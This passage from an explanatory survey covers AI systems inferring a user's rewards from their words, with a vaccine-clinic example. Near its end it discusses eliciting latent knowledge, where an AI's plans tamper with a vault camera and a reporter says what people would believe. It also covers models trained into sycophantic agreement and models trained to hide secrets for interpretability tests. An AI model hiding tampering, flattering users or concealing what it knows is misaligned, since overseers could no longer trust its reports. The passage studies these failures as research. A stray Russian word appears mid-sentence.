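"Test a vial first" is weaker evidence than it looks, because a nurse with a c of 0.1 loses only 0.4 points if the assistant runs the test and might easily ask for one too. The third sentence leads to the same posterior as the first, even though it is a much less useful instruction. Neither sentence's expected reward depends on c, so from either one the assistant learns only that the nurse passed over "Don't throw that box out". If that sentence had never occurred to the nurse, each of the other two would be equally likely under both values of c, and the posterior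 would stay at 50%. The assistant can't see which alternatives the nurse considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about them can make the inferred reward worse.

### Actions and preferences in one sentence

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, tested this kind of inference on sentences that people wrote. They paired online workers as customer and assistant in a flight-booking game. The customer received a random reward function, with a weight between −1 and 1 on each of eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. In the first round, both players saw three flights and the customer described the best one. In later rounds, the assistant could book a flight from a new set or ask for another description. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking for another description lost 20, so customers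 had a reason to give descriptions that would also help in later rounds. The dataset has 2,568 utterances from 813 games.

Some customers only picked out a flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), and others tried to describe their preferences in general. Many did a bit of both. Suppose the best flight is an expensive one with JetBlue. A system that first works out which flight the customer means, and then infers preferences from the flight, may conclude that the customer likes expensive flights. But a customer who says "the JetBlue flight" has chosen to mention the airline and not the price. The speaker model that Lin and colleagues built therefore has two parts:

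$$P(u\mid r)=\alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u\mid r)+(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u\mid r)$$

The first part is the probability of saying u to get the right flight booked now, and the second is the probability of saying u to describe the reward function. They set α to 0.5 and trained neural networks on the games to estimate both parts.

The evaluation measured how often each model's inferred preferences picked the customer's best flight from 1,000 random sets of three, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The baseline that maps language to an action first (α = 1) scored 52.8%. Using only the description of preferences (α = 0) gave 57.8%, and the full model reached 59.1%. Knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others would give 60.2%. The direct description was most useful after one or two utterances. In later utterances, customers tended to repeat the same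 strong preferences, while each new flight they chose still gave some information about all eight features.

The full model does only slightly better than the description-only model, partly because it gives both readings of every sentence equal weight. Choosing the better reading each time, with hindsight, would have raised accuracy to 62.9%. The component that identified the requested flight was also right only 74% of the time, and its errors carried over into the inferred preferences. Real customers may be harder to understand than these players, because the researchers tested on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had communicated best.

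Lin and colleagues found that it helped to model how customers with given preferences talk, which the system learned from customers' sentences. Two versions that inferred preferences directly from words, without calculating how likely each utterance was, scored lower, at 53.6% and 52.7%. There was no further gain from assuming that customers choose their descriptions to influence the listener's beliefs about the reward.

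### Instructions, descriptions and autonomy

With α fixed at 0.5, the flight model assumes that every customer cares equally about the current booking and about later ones. *How to talk so AI will learn* ties this balance to how much the agent will do unsupervised. The speaker has a *horizon* H, the number of decisions the agent will make after hearing the utterance. The speaker sees only the first of these decisions, and values an utterance at

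$$U(u)=\frac1H\,U_{\text{present}}(u)+\left(1-\frac1H\right)U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

where the two terms are the agent's expected reward in the situation the speaker can see and in an average future one. At H = 1 only the present counts. At H = 4 the future has three quarters of the weight.

The paper's example is a guide who advises tourists on picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds, one for each combination of three colours and three textures, and each colour or texture adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's value. Each patch contains three kinds. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or describe the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". If tourists follow an instruction literally, they pick at random in any patch that lacks that kind of mushroom.

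In simulations, tourists who were given instructions earned the highest possible average, 1.75 points, when they would visit only one patch. Descriptions did better for longer trips, and simulated guides eventually used only descriptions. Instructions became more useful when each patch had more mushrooms, because the value of one feature often isn't enough to identify the best mushroom. Similarly, the clinic's nurse would do better to say "Give out box 12" before leaving for an hour, but "a useless dose is far worse than a wasted one" before leaving the assistant alone all weekend.

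The researchers then tested this with people. The 99 participants who passed comprehension and attention checks each advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 utterances. Each tourist visited one, two or four patches. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the rest. They chose their advice from menus, so the experiment tested which messages people pick rather than how well a system interprets free text.

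Several simulated listeners received this advice. The table shows how much each earned per choice in an average new patch, and its total regret when it started from the advice and then learned from 25 choices of its own.

| Listener | Points per choice | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
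| Pragmatic, told the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener in the last row infers the horizon as well as the reward. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the present patch, so the listener generalises from it cautiously, while a description suggests that the speaker is thinking about later patches. This listener earned slightly more per choice than the one that knew the true horizon, presumably because people didn't follow the theory exactly.

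The pragmatic listener's advantage over the literal listener came entirely from instructions, where it scored 0.42 points higher on average. On descriptions it scored 0.07 points lower. A literal listener told to take the spotted red mushroom learns nothing about a patch without one, while a pragmatic listener infers that spots or redness are probably valuable. The small loss on descriptions arose because the speaker model wrongly assumed that speakers care only about the tourist's reward. Such a speaker should sometimes exaggerate, saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1, to make the tourist choose more decisively. The participants almost always told the truth, so the listener discounted accurate statements.

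### When the speaker model is wrong

A wrong speaker model can do much more damage in the clinic. Suppose the nurse picks a true sentence at random without weighing its effect, where a sentence counts as true if it allows the action the nurse thinks best. A nurse with a c of 5 wants a test, which all three sentences allow, and so says each of them a third of the time. A nurse with a c of 0.1 wants the whole box given out, which only "Don't throw that box out" allows, and so always says it. After that sentence, the correct posterior for c = 5 is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 25%. The pragmatic assistant puts it at 0.1% and gives out the box. If c is 5, the expected result is −8.5, compared with 6.2 for a test.

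An assistant that expects a literal nurse avoids this. At a 25% chance that c is 5, giving out the box is worth only 0.25 × (−8.5) + 0.75 × 6.6, or 2.8, so it runs the test. The other two sentences also lead it to test. Averaged over both values of c, the four combinations earn:

| | Assistant expects words chosen for effect | Assistant expects literal words |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse chooses words for effect | 6.3 | 6.2 |
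| Nurse speaks literally | 4.0 | 6.2 |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this asymmetry is general. They compare a literal person, who acts without trying to teach, with a *pedagogic* one, who acts so as to inform the robot. Each robot makes the best possible use of the person it expects. Their proof takes three steps:

1. Faced with a pedagogic person, the robot that expects one does at least as well as the robot that expects a literal person.
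2. With the robot that expects a literal person, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, since teaching is supposed to help.
3. Faced with a literal person, the robot that expects one does at least as well as the robot that expects a teacher.

Steps 2 and 3 together imply that mistaking a teacher for a literal person is never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teacher. Which robot to build also depends on how common each type of person is and how much is at stake. In the clinic, assuming that a nurse chooses words for effect gains 0.1 points when right and loses more than 2 when wrong, so it raises the average score only if at least 96% of nurses speak that way.

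Milli and Dragan also tested the idea on recorded demonstrations by 60 people, who moved through a grid where tiles of some colours were safe and others lost them points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their path and that they would share in the learner's score. Even with them, the robot designed to learn from a teacher was slightly less accurate than the one designed to learn from a literal person. One reason is that the teaching model fitted only 70% of these participants better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mix of people, the accuracy of the robot designed for teachers fell to 90%, while the other robot's hardly changed. This accounts for only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

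A more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily improve the robot's inferences. A mixture of the literal and teaching models predicted the demonstrations much better than either alone, but the robot's inferences were no better. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen using an example with two models and nine observations. The first model makes the observations four times as probable as the second does, but when each is used to infer the hidden causes, the first gives the correct set of causes a probability of 12.5% and the second gives it 14.8%. The first model predicts better overall because it is better at predicting observations whose cause was already obvious. Similarly, a speaker model that predicts exactly how a nurse words a stock order may still be poor at inferring c.

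Mistakes about the speaker's horizon have a similar effect. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) simulates a speaker who considers only the patch in view and a listener who assumes a longer horizon. The listener infers general lessons from advice about one patch and does worse than a literal listener. A listener who infers the horizon along with the reward avoids this risk but draws weaker conclusions.

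The clinic's assistant can hedge in the same way. If it allows a 10% chance that the nurse speaks literally, "Don't throw that box out" leaves a 5.5% chance that c is 5. Testing is the better action whenever that chance is above 2.6%, so the assistant would test. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5, which assumes a less careful speaker, leaves a 4% chance and leads to the same decision. Neither change helps if the nurse is wrong about the box itself, a separate problem covered in a later section.

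### Language models as speaker models

The speaker models so far cover a few dozen messages or one narrow kind of conversation. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so it can in principle supply P(u | r) even when the user says something unexpected. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) prompts a language model to play a person with a particular goal and measures how likely the model is, in that role, to say what the user said. A request for cake is then better evidence that the user wants cocoa than that they want noodles. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, 2024) uses a language model to score how likely an instruction is under each plan the speaker might have, and combines the scores with evidence from the speaker's actions. Its inferences closely matched those of human raters.

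Later systems use cruder questions. *AutoToM* (2025) asks a language model whether an utterance is likely or unlikely given the speaker's goal and beliefs. *Where and What* (2026), a paper on shopping recommendations, compares how well an utterance fits a user who likes an item with how well it fits one who dislikes it.

A speaker model is *calibrated* if people with a given reward function say each thing about as often as the model predicts. A listener that combines a calibrated speaker model with a sound prior will be right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Few studies directly test whether speaker models are calibrated, and the indirect evidence is not very encouraging.

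Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built an agent that learns the rules and goals of simple video games from its own play and one piece of written advice. For each set of rules it considers, the agent uses a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to estimate the probability that someone who believed those rules would write exactly that advice. Advice from human players cut the median number of lives the agent needed from 2.5 to 1.25. But the agent learned more from advice written by another copy of itself, even when that advice drew on recordings of people's games. People included analogies, feelings and general strategies, which the language model handled poorly. The agent also gave advice too much weight. After a player wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous, it avoided them for three whole episodes.

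Colas and colleagues acknowledge that the language model is "not an accurate model of human speakers", but reply that only relative probabilities matter. Bayes' rule does use only relative probabilities, so errors in them distort the listener's confidence. If a remark is three times as likely under one reward function as under another, but the model estimates that it is a hundred times as likely, a listener that started with even odds will be 99% sure when it should be 75% sure.

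*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) compares how language models and people interpret exaggerated numbers, such as a price that a speaker inflates to show annoyance. A rational speech acts model built entirely from a language model's estimates matched people's interpretations better than the language model's direct answers did. A version that took only the priors from the language model matched them better still, which suggests that the language model's estimates of what people would say were the weaker part.

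*QuickLAP* (2025), a method for correcting robots by speech and physical pushes, uses a language model to read the correction and propose how far the reward should shift. The robot treats this proposal as a noisy measurement, which avoids estimating the probability of a sentence. Calibration is still a problem, because the method needs an accurate estimate of how noisy these measurements are.

Other experiments test language models as listeners. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) adapted the flight task so that simulated customers revealed their preferences only by choosing flights. Over five rounds, a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly improved from 58% to 81% accuracy. The best of eight language models, Llama 3 70B, improved from 45% to 58%, and five of the eight improved by three points or less. Google Research's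 *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* says that untrained models often use rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Qiu and colleagues took three smaller models that had finished at 37% or 38% and trained them to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses, including the wrong ones. The models then finished at between 68% and 76%, compared with 53% to 62% when they were trained on the correct answers.

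Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the same trained models more closely. The model trained to imitate the Bayesian program agreed with its recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers, and it was better at being unsure when the program was. Both models still put more probability on their preferred flight than the program did. This may not matter for booking a flight, since the top choice is the same. In the clinic, a speaker model that correctly ranks c = 0.1 as more likely than c = 5 can still lead to the wrong action, because the right action depends on whether the probability of c = 5 is above or below 2.6%.

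## Linking a user's words to variables in the AI's model

The speaker models in the previous section assume it is already clear what each sentence is about. "Test a vial first" names an action on a short list, and "blue is −2" names a feature of a mushroom. When a nurse says that vaccine should be "usable", the assistant has no such list to match the word against. How hard it is to ground the word depends on whether the assistant's model has a variable for what the nurse means, and whether anyone can tell which one it is.

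### When the features are known

Grounding is easiest when the reward is a weighted sum of features that the user and the AI both recognise. The AI then only has to learn the weights, w. Sumers and colleagues, who sorted feedback into evaluative, imperative and descriptive, turn a comment into evidence about w in three steps:

1. A sentiment program scores how positive the comment is. "Keep it up excellent" gets +17 and "I think Yellow is bad" gets −16.
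2. A classifier decides which form of feedback the comment is, and the form determines which features it concerns. Praise and blame concern everything the learner just did. "Top left would have been better" concerns the objects in the top left corner, and "Yellow is bad" concerns yellow alone.
3. A regression treats the score as a noisy measurement of the reward on those features, and updates the weights.

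If ζ is the sentiment score and f lists how much of each feature the comment is about, the third step assumes that

$$\zeta\sim\mathcal N(f\cdot w,\;\sigma^2)$$

In the clinic, suppose the two features are a steady temperature and a large stock. The nurse writes "Great week" after a week with both, and the comment scores +17. Half of f goes to each feature. With the settings from the experiment (weights that start at 0 with a variance of 25, and a noise variance of 0.5), both weights rise to 16.3. The nurse then adds "All that stock is bad", which scores −16. The weight on stock falls to −14.8. The weight on temperature rises to 45.2, although the nurse didn't mention it, because temperature must now account for the praise in the first comment despite the large stock.

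The researchers paired online workers in a game to see how people teach. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot among 20 coloured shapes and collect some. The teacher could see what each shape was worth, from −10 to 10, and sent chat messages after each round. The 104 pairs played ten rounds each and produced 1,040 messages. Praise or blame appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34%, and remarks about what the learner should have done in 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learners improved.

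The researchers then built three artificial learners. The "literal" one follows the steps above, using lists of synonyms for the shapes and colours. The "pragmatic" one also assumes that a bare mention such as "pink circles" is praise, and that features the teacher doesn't mention are probably not worth having. The third is a small neural network trained on the human games to predict the weights directly from the words and the learner's behaviour. Another 148 people taught these learners live. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

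| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner came close to human learners, even though the humans saw their score after each round. The pragmatic learner's assumptions helped most with descriptions. In a separate test with only descriptions, it scored 58.2 and the literal learner scored 40.6. The neural network handled negative descriptions badly, probably because teachers rarely wrote them.

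The assumption about unmentioned features suits a game in which most shapes are not worth the trip. It would work poorly in the clinic. If the nurse thanked the assistant for a steady temperature, the assistant would lower its estimate of how much the nurse values everything else, including having measles vaccine in stock. The game also had only a few shapes and colours, all with familiar names, and the researchers knew in advance that nothing else affected the reward.

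### Finding the features that matter

A refrigerator's records contain hundreds of variables, and any one remark is about only a few of them. With little data, a learner can easily attach the reward to the wrong ones. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, reduce this risk by asking people to compare individual features as well as whole items. A participant says which of two mushrooms is better overall and which has the better colour, size and so on, then describes in words which features decided the choice. The reward model is trained to fit the overall choices and the single-feature choices, with equal weight on each.

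The description also lets the method create more comparisons. The nurse in the first section, who preferred last week because the back shelf froze this week, should still prefer last week if the two weeks swapped stock levels, waste or number of messages. These three unmentioned features can be swapped in seven combinations, so one remark turns a single comparison into eight. The method only swaps values that occurred in the original pair, which is sensible because a nurse who doesn't care whether the clinic has 40 vials or 45 would still care if it had none.

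In simulations with mushrooms that had six features, this method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning to reach an accurate reward. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. The researchers also tested the method on real language, using descriptions from the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues. GPT-4 marked which of eight features each description made relevant, and the method again learned faster across 20 reward functions.

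Peng and colleagues also compared how much effort each method took in a study of 36 people. Participants who answered a question about every feature took longer and found the task harder than those who only compared mushrooms. Those who compared mushrooms and also described the important features in words did not take significantly longer than those who only compared, though with twelve people in each group the study could have missed a moderate difference. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the system can match each feature a person names to the right part of its own representation, which is difficult in practice.

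Language can also tell a learner what to ignore. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, taught a robot arm to hand over a mug of coffee. The arm's state consists of 19 numbers for the position and rotation of its hand, a table, a laptop and a person. Each demonstration comes with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", and GPT-4o marks which of the 19 numbers the instruction makes relevant. These marks form a *mask*. Training then adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time, and penalises the reward model if its output changes:

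$$\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb E\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell)-r(s\mid \ell)\,\bigr|$$

Here ℓ is the instruction, m_j is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if not, and s^(j) is the state s with noise in number j. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero is simpler, but the reward model loses useful information whenever GPT-4o wrongly marks a number as irrelevant. With GPT-4o's masks, this simpler method did poorly, while the penalty still worked.

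A third model in the comparison received the instruction as an input but had no mask. It needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform about as well as the penalty method. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the penalty method's regret was 59.4% lower than this model's when the masks were perfect and 44.8% lower when GPT-4o supplied them. Grounding errors account for the difference between these two figures.

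A vague instruction such as "Stay away" is harder to ground because it doesn't specify what to avoid. Hwang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 compare each demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggest what the person was avoiding. The suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. With the vague instructions, 53% of the numbers that the mask marked as relevant were relevant. This rose to 71% after clarification, compared with 79% for instructions that were clear from the start. But the mask marked slightly fewer of the relevant numbers after clarification, 88% instead of 91%, presumably because a wrong guess about the object leaves out the right one.

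Sometimes a user's instruction leaves out what matters to them. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, look for pairs of demonstrations that differ although the instruction is the same. In one case, a person steering a robot to throw away a can went straight across a shirt on the floor but around a drill. The system gave GPT-4 descriptions of both scenes and told it that the behaviour had changed. GPT-4 then proposed hidden preferences that might explain the change, such as avoiding electronics, and gave each a probability. If the probabilities are spread too evenly, the system asks the user. After training on the drill and the shirt, the robot also walked around a laptop, which it had not seen in training.

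In nine simulated scenarios, this method generally succeeded more often than the alternatives, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. Twelve study participants found that describing a preference in a sentence took much less effort than correcting the system's list of relevant features. When the preference was personal, such as a favourite food, asking the user led to better results than relying on GPT-4's guess.

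The robot's remaining failures came mostly from captioning. The vision software would detect an object but describe it poorly, and GPT-4 can only select features that are described to it in words. The clinic's assistant would face the same limit. Given the instruction "Keep the temperature steady", a mask might mark the thermometer reading as relevant and treat everything else, including the laboratory results, as noise. Potency would not be on the list of features, because no sensor in the refrigerator measures it.

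### When the word refers to something hidden

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why a list of sensor readings would not be enough. People care about the actual state of the world, not their evidence or opinion of it. The nurse wants children to be immune, including those who move away and lose touch with the clinic. In Wentworth's terms, human values depend on *latent variables*, quantities in a person's model of the world that the person infers instead of observing. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to those variables, and to define what "corresponds" means. Some of the variables may correspond to nothing, as when a person cares whether ghosts are happy.

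A helpful AI that plans with the user's model inherits the user's mistakes, such as a nurse's belief that vials that look normal can't have frozen. But the AI's own, more accurate model may lack the variables that the user's reward function depends on. For example, it might predict every laboratory result from the sizes of particles in the liquid, without any variable that means "potent".

Asking for more feedback doesn't necessarily help. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but overlooks killings that the pictures don't show. The AI concludes that people want mass killings kept out of the news. It could ask the person to rank its actions instead, but then the person would have to predict the consequences using their own limited model of the world.

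An agent can face a similar problem by itself when it replaces its model of the world. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose reward function is defined on the states of an old model. An *ontology*, in this sense, is the set of things that a model says exist. To carry the reward over, de Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each state s′ of the new model into a probability distribution over states s of the old one. The new reward is then the average of the old reward:

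$$U_{\text{new}}(s')=\sum_{s}\varphi(s\mid s')\,U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

To choose φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map in the opposite direction and looks for the pair that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible. To simulate an action in the new model, one translates the state into the old model, applies the action there and translates the result back. The best pair minimizes the difference between these indirect predictions and the direct ones, both for the action's effect and for what the agent will see.

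In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A search for the best maps matches the new ends to the old ends, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth cell to the old third. It splits the new middle cell about evenly between the old second and third. The reward therefore stays at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

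The result is less obvious if the reward was for standing in the old third cell. The same map gives the new third cell a reward of about 0.5 and the new fourth cell a reward of 1, so the agent would stand one step from the right-hand end. That is correct if the user wanted it near that end, but wrong if the user wanted it two steps from the left-hand end. These were the same place in the old corridor, and we can't tell from the structure of the two models which one the user meant.

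de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also requires both models to be written out in full, with the same sensors and actions, and nobody has a written copy of the nurse's model.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when a translation between two models is guaranteed to exist. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two sets of observations, and each agent has a latent variable that makes the sets independent once its value is known. The first agent's variable is guaranteed to be computable from the second's, whichever such variable the second agent uses, if and only if each set of observations alone determines the first agent's variable. An approximate version of the theorem holds when these conditions are nearly true.

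The question of whether a box of vaccine froze meets the theorem's conditions if either all ten vials froze or none did. Perfect tests on any five vials would then reveal the answer, and so would tests on the other five. The state of a single vial beside the cooling vent doesn't meet the conditions if the rest of the box was further away, because testing the other nine vials would reveal too little about it. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't identify which part of the assistant's model holds the answer or which translatable concept the nurse's word refers to.

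### Two readings of "usable"

The assistant could link "usable" to the vaccine's potency, or to what the nurse would believe about its potency. Suppose it learns the word from the nurse's answers about past boxes:

| Box | Potent? | The nurse believes it is potent? | The nurse calls it usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady log, undamaged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vials frozen solid on arrival | No | No | No |
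| Left on the counter all weekend | No | No | No |
| Froze while a misplaced probe showed 5 °C | No | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows fit both readings. The last row fits only the reading based on belief, which is the wrong one.

Suppose the nurse gives 100 answers, each with a 5% chance of being a slip. In 97 cases the nurse's belief is correct, so the answers are equally likely under both readings and don't change the odds. In the other three, the nurse trusts a flat log and is mistaken. Each of these answers has a probability of 95% under the belief reading and 5% under the potency reading, so together they favour the belief reading by 19³, or about 6,900 to 1. If the nurse answers only when certain and is always right, there are no such cases, and no number of answers would change the odds.

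*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem using an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted video. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video still looks perfect. To predict that video accurately, the AI's model has to represent the tampering in some form. One could train a *reporter*, an added component that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" But people can supply training answers only for situations they understand.

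A *direct translator* is a reporter that translates the model's representation of events into human terms. A *human simulator* is a reporter that predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in training if the people labeling the data make no mistakes; otherwise, the human simulator fits the labels better. Only the direct translator reports a theft that people could not detect. In the clinic example, the direct translator corresponds to the potency reading and the human simulator to the belief reading.

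Obtaining better answers reduces the number of cases in which the human simulator fails, but doesn't remove them all. For example, the clinic could test some boxes with flat logs and have the nurse answer after seeing the test report. This would rule out a reporter that gives "what the nurse would believe from the log", but not one that gives "what the nurse would believe from the log and every available test". The второй reporter would still be wrong if the vaccine failed in a way the tests don't cover. Christiano and colleagues make the same argument through a series of proposals. If the person who tampers with the vault also labels the data, a reporter can simulate the best reasoning that is possible with human concepts. If AI assistants teach people new science, it can simulate the better-informed people.

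Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator needs a full model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the AI's model, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the AI's model describes individual atoms, even "how many people are in the room" may need a very long entry. Once the dictionary is more complicated than the model of human reasoning, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

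These arguments use a deliberately harsh standard, under which a training method fails if it would produce a human simulator in any plausible case. They do not show that this outcome is likely. They also assume that a word's meaning has to come from labelled answers, whereas dialogic reinforcement learning would build a shared language through formal questions.

### Human concepts inside language models

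A language model may already have the user's concepts, in which case it doesn't need a dictionary for an alien ontology. Its training text includes many documents about vaccines, so it probably has a concept of potency before the nurse says anything. A few answers might then be enough to select that concept, just as a child can learn a new word from a few examples. Wentworth and Lorell cite this ability as evidence that people share most of their concepts before they learn the words for them. They also point out that separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations, many of which people can interpret.

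*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews further supporting research. Researchers have found patterns inside language models that indicate whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. In other work, a strong model trained on a weaker model's faulty answers became more accurate than the weaker model. A strong enough starting concept can evidently outweigh some wrong labels, so the figure of 6,900 to 1 need not be decisive. But the strong models also copied some of the errors, and Harris and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem with systematic errors, such as rewarding agreement with the user. The same problem could arise when a nurse trusts a flat log, because that error is also systematic.

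Reading a concept directly from a model's internal activity would avoid the need to infer it from behaviour. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) provides a way to test this, using models trained to hold a piece of information and hide it when asked. One model has a secret word, another follows a coded instruction in its prompt, and a third has information about the user's gender. The researchers know each secret, so they can check whether a method finds it.

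The method in *Activation Oracles* (2025) uses a second language model to answer questions in plain English about the first model's internal activity. It did better than every earlier interpretability method in these tests, which is real progress at extracting information that a model doesn't state. But it got the secret word right only 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of the others. The task is also easier than the clinic's. The researchers chose an ordinary word as the secret, so its meaning is clear and they can check the answer. In the clinic, nobody could check an answer about a form of damage that no nurse or laboratory has noticed.

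Harris and colleagues try to elicit the right concept by describing the evaluator. Each training example is labeled with how reliable its feedback is. When the model is used, the label describes a better evaluator than any in training. The clinic could label some answers "the nurse saw only the log" and others "the nurse saw the laboratory report", and then tell the assistant that its evaluator knows the true potency.

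In the researchers' main test, a small model had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. When the answer was wrong, the model received 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing. The label showed the reward for agreeing. When the researchers then used a label for an evaluator that gives no points for false agreement, the model wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs with sharply different results. Six learned to follow the label, and three kept agreeing with the user.

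In a second test, they trained a model on politically slanted articles labeled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little less than half of the drop caused by the biased training.

The addition test shows that a description can lead the model to give an answer that the feedback partly discouraged. But the training data included examples in which the honest answer received more reward, because agreement earned less than 1 point. There would be no such examples for damage that every evaluator overlooks. The experiment also measured only the model's answers, not how it arrived at them.

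Having a human concept also doesn't determine which of the two readings a model will adopt. The text that teaches a language model about potency also teaches it what nurses write when a log looks normal. Christiano and colleagues raised this concern about language models in 2021: a model's words might express its own beliefs or might predict what a person would say. The models in these experiments are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. A stronger model probably has a more accurate concept of potency but is probably also better at predicting what nurses write. A more direct test would train a model only on boxes where the nurse and the laboratory agree, then ask it about boxes where the laboratory found damage that the nurse had missed.

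## Dialogic reinforcement learning: formal questions with natural-language explanations

The assistant could wrongly conclude from a hundred answers about past boxes that "usable" means "the nurse believes it is potent". The nurse could rule out that reading in a minute if the assistant asked about it. But the assistant would need a language in which this reading and the correct one are different statements, and a way to explain both to someone who doesn't know that language. *Dialogic reinforcement learning*, Kosoy's proposal from the first section, is a design for an AI that asks such questions. The user judges the explanation attached to each question before answering the question.

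### Doing well by the user's own beliefs

The goal is a *subjective regret bound*. Let β be the user's *knowledge state*, meaning the probabilities the user gives to each combination of an environment and a reward function. Let U_γ(π, w) be the average reward per step that policy π earns if combination w is the true one and γ is the discount factor. The AI's policy π should then satisfy

$$\max_{\pi'}\mathbb E_{w\sim\beta}\left[U_\gamma(\pi',w)\right]-\mathbb E_{w\sim\beta}\left[U_\gamma(\pi,w)\right]\;\longrightarrow\;0\quad\text{as }\gamma\to1$$

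In Kosoy's work on imperceptible rewards, the comparison agent knew the true environment. Here it knows only what the user knows, but uses that knowledge optimally.

Suppose c is 0.1 and the assistant knows this. It puts the chance that the box froze at 31%, so it gives out all ten vials. The nurse has heard about a long power cut on Saturday and puts the chance at 90%. Given the nurse's beliefs, giving out the box is worth 0.1 points and testing a vial is worth 0.9. So the assistant has to learn what the nurse knows about the refrigerator as well as the reward function, which is why Kosoy wants a protocol that can transmit the user's whole knowledge state.

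Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) is an overview of a research programme to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. It defends judging an AI by its user's beliefs, even though they could be wrong. Someone choosing which AI to run can only choose by their own beliefs and values. An AI that starts from those beliefs and then sees more evidence can also achieve more than the user could. For example, a nurse may think that normal-looking vials probably haven't frozen, but would change their mind after a laboratory report. The best policy by the nurse's own beliefs is to test the vials when enough is at stake and act on the result. This defence doesn't help if the nurse is certain that normal-looking vials haven't frozen. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so an assistant with that nurse's beliefs would explain away every bad report.

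### The formal language and the model

Kosoy calls the formal language F and the AI's model M. The model describes how the environment works, what the user values, and *corruption*, meaning any process that manipulates the user or makes the user's answers unreliable. The design allows for different theories of value. The reward could be instrumental or one the AI perceives directly. The user's preferences could change over time, or the user could be unable to assign probabilities to some possibilities.

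M also includes the conversation, so the assistant can consider the hypothesis that a nurse who has just answered ten questions will say "yes" to the eleventh without reading it.

A formal question can ask for the probability of a sentence in F, such as one stating that box 12 froze on Saturday, or for the expected value of a numerical expression, such as c. Questions about important features of the world would be very long and complex, and Kosoy doesn't expect users to understand them unaided. Each formal question q_F therefore comes with an annotation q_N in the natural language N.

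### One question from formula to answer

Suppose the assistant wants to know c. In F, the question could ask for

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{R(\text{discard }v)-R(\text{inject }v)}{R(\text{inject }v')-R(\text{discard }v')}\right]$$

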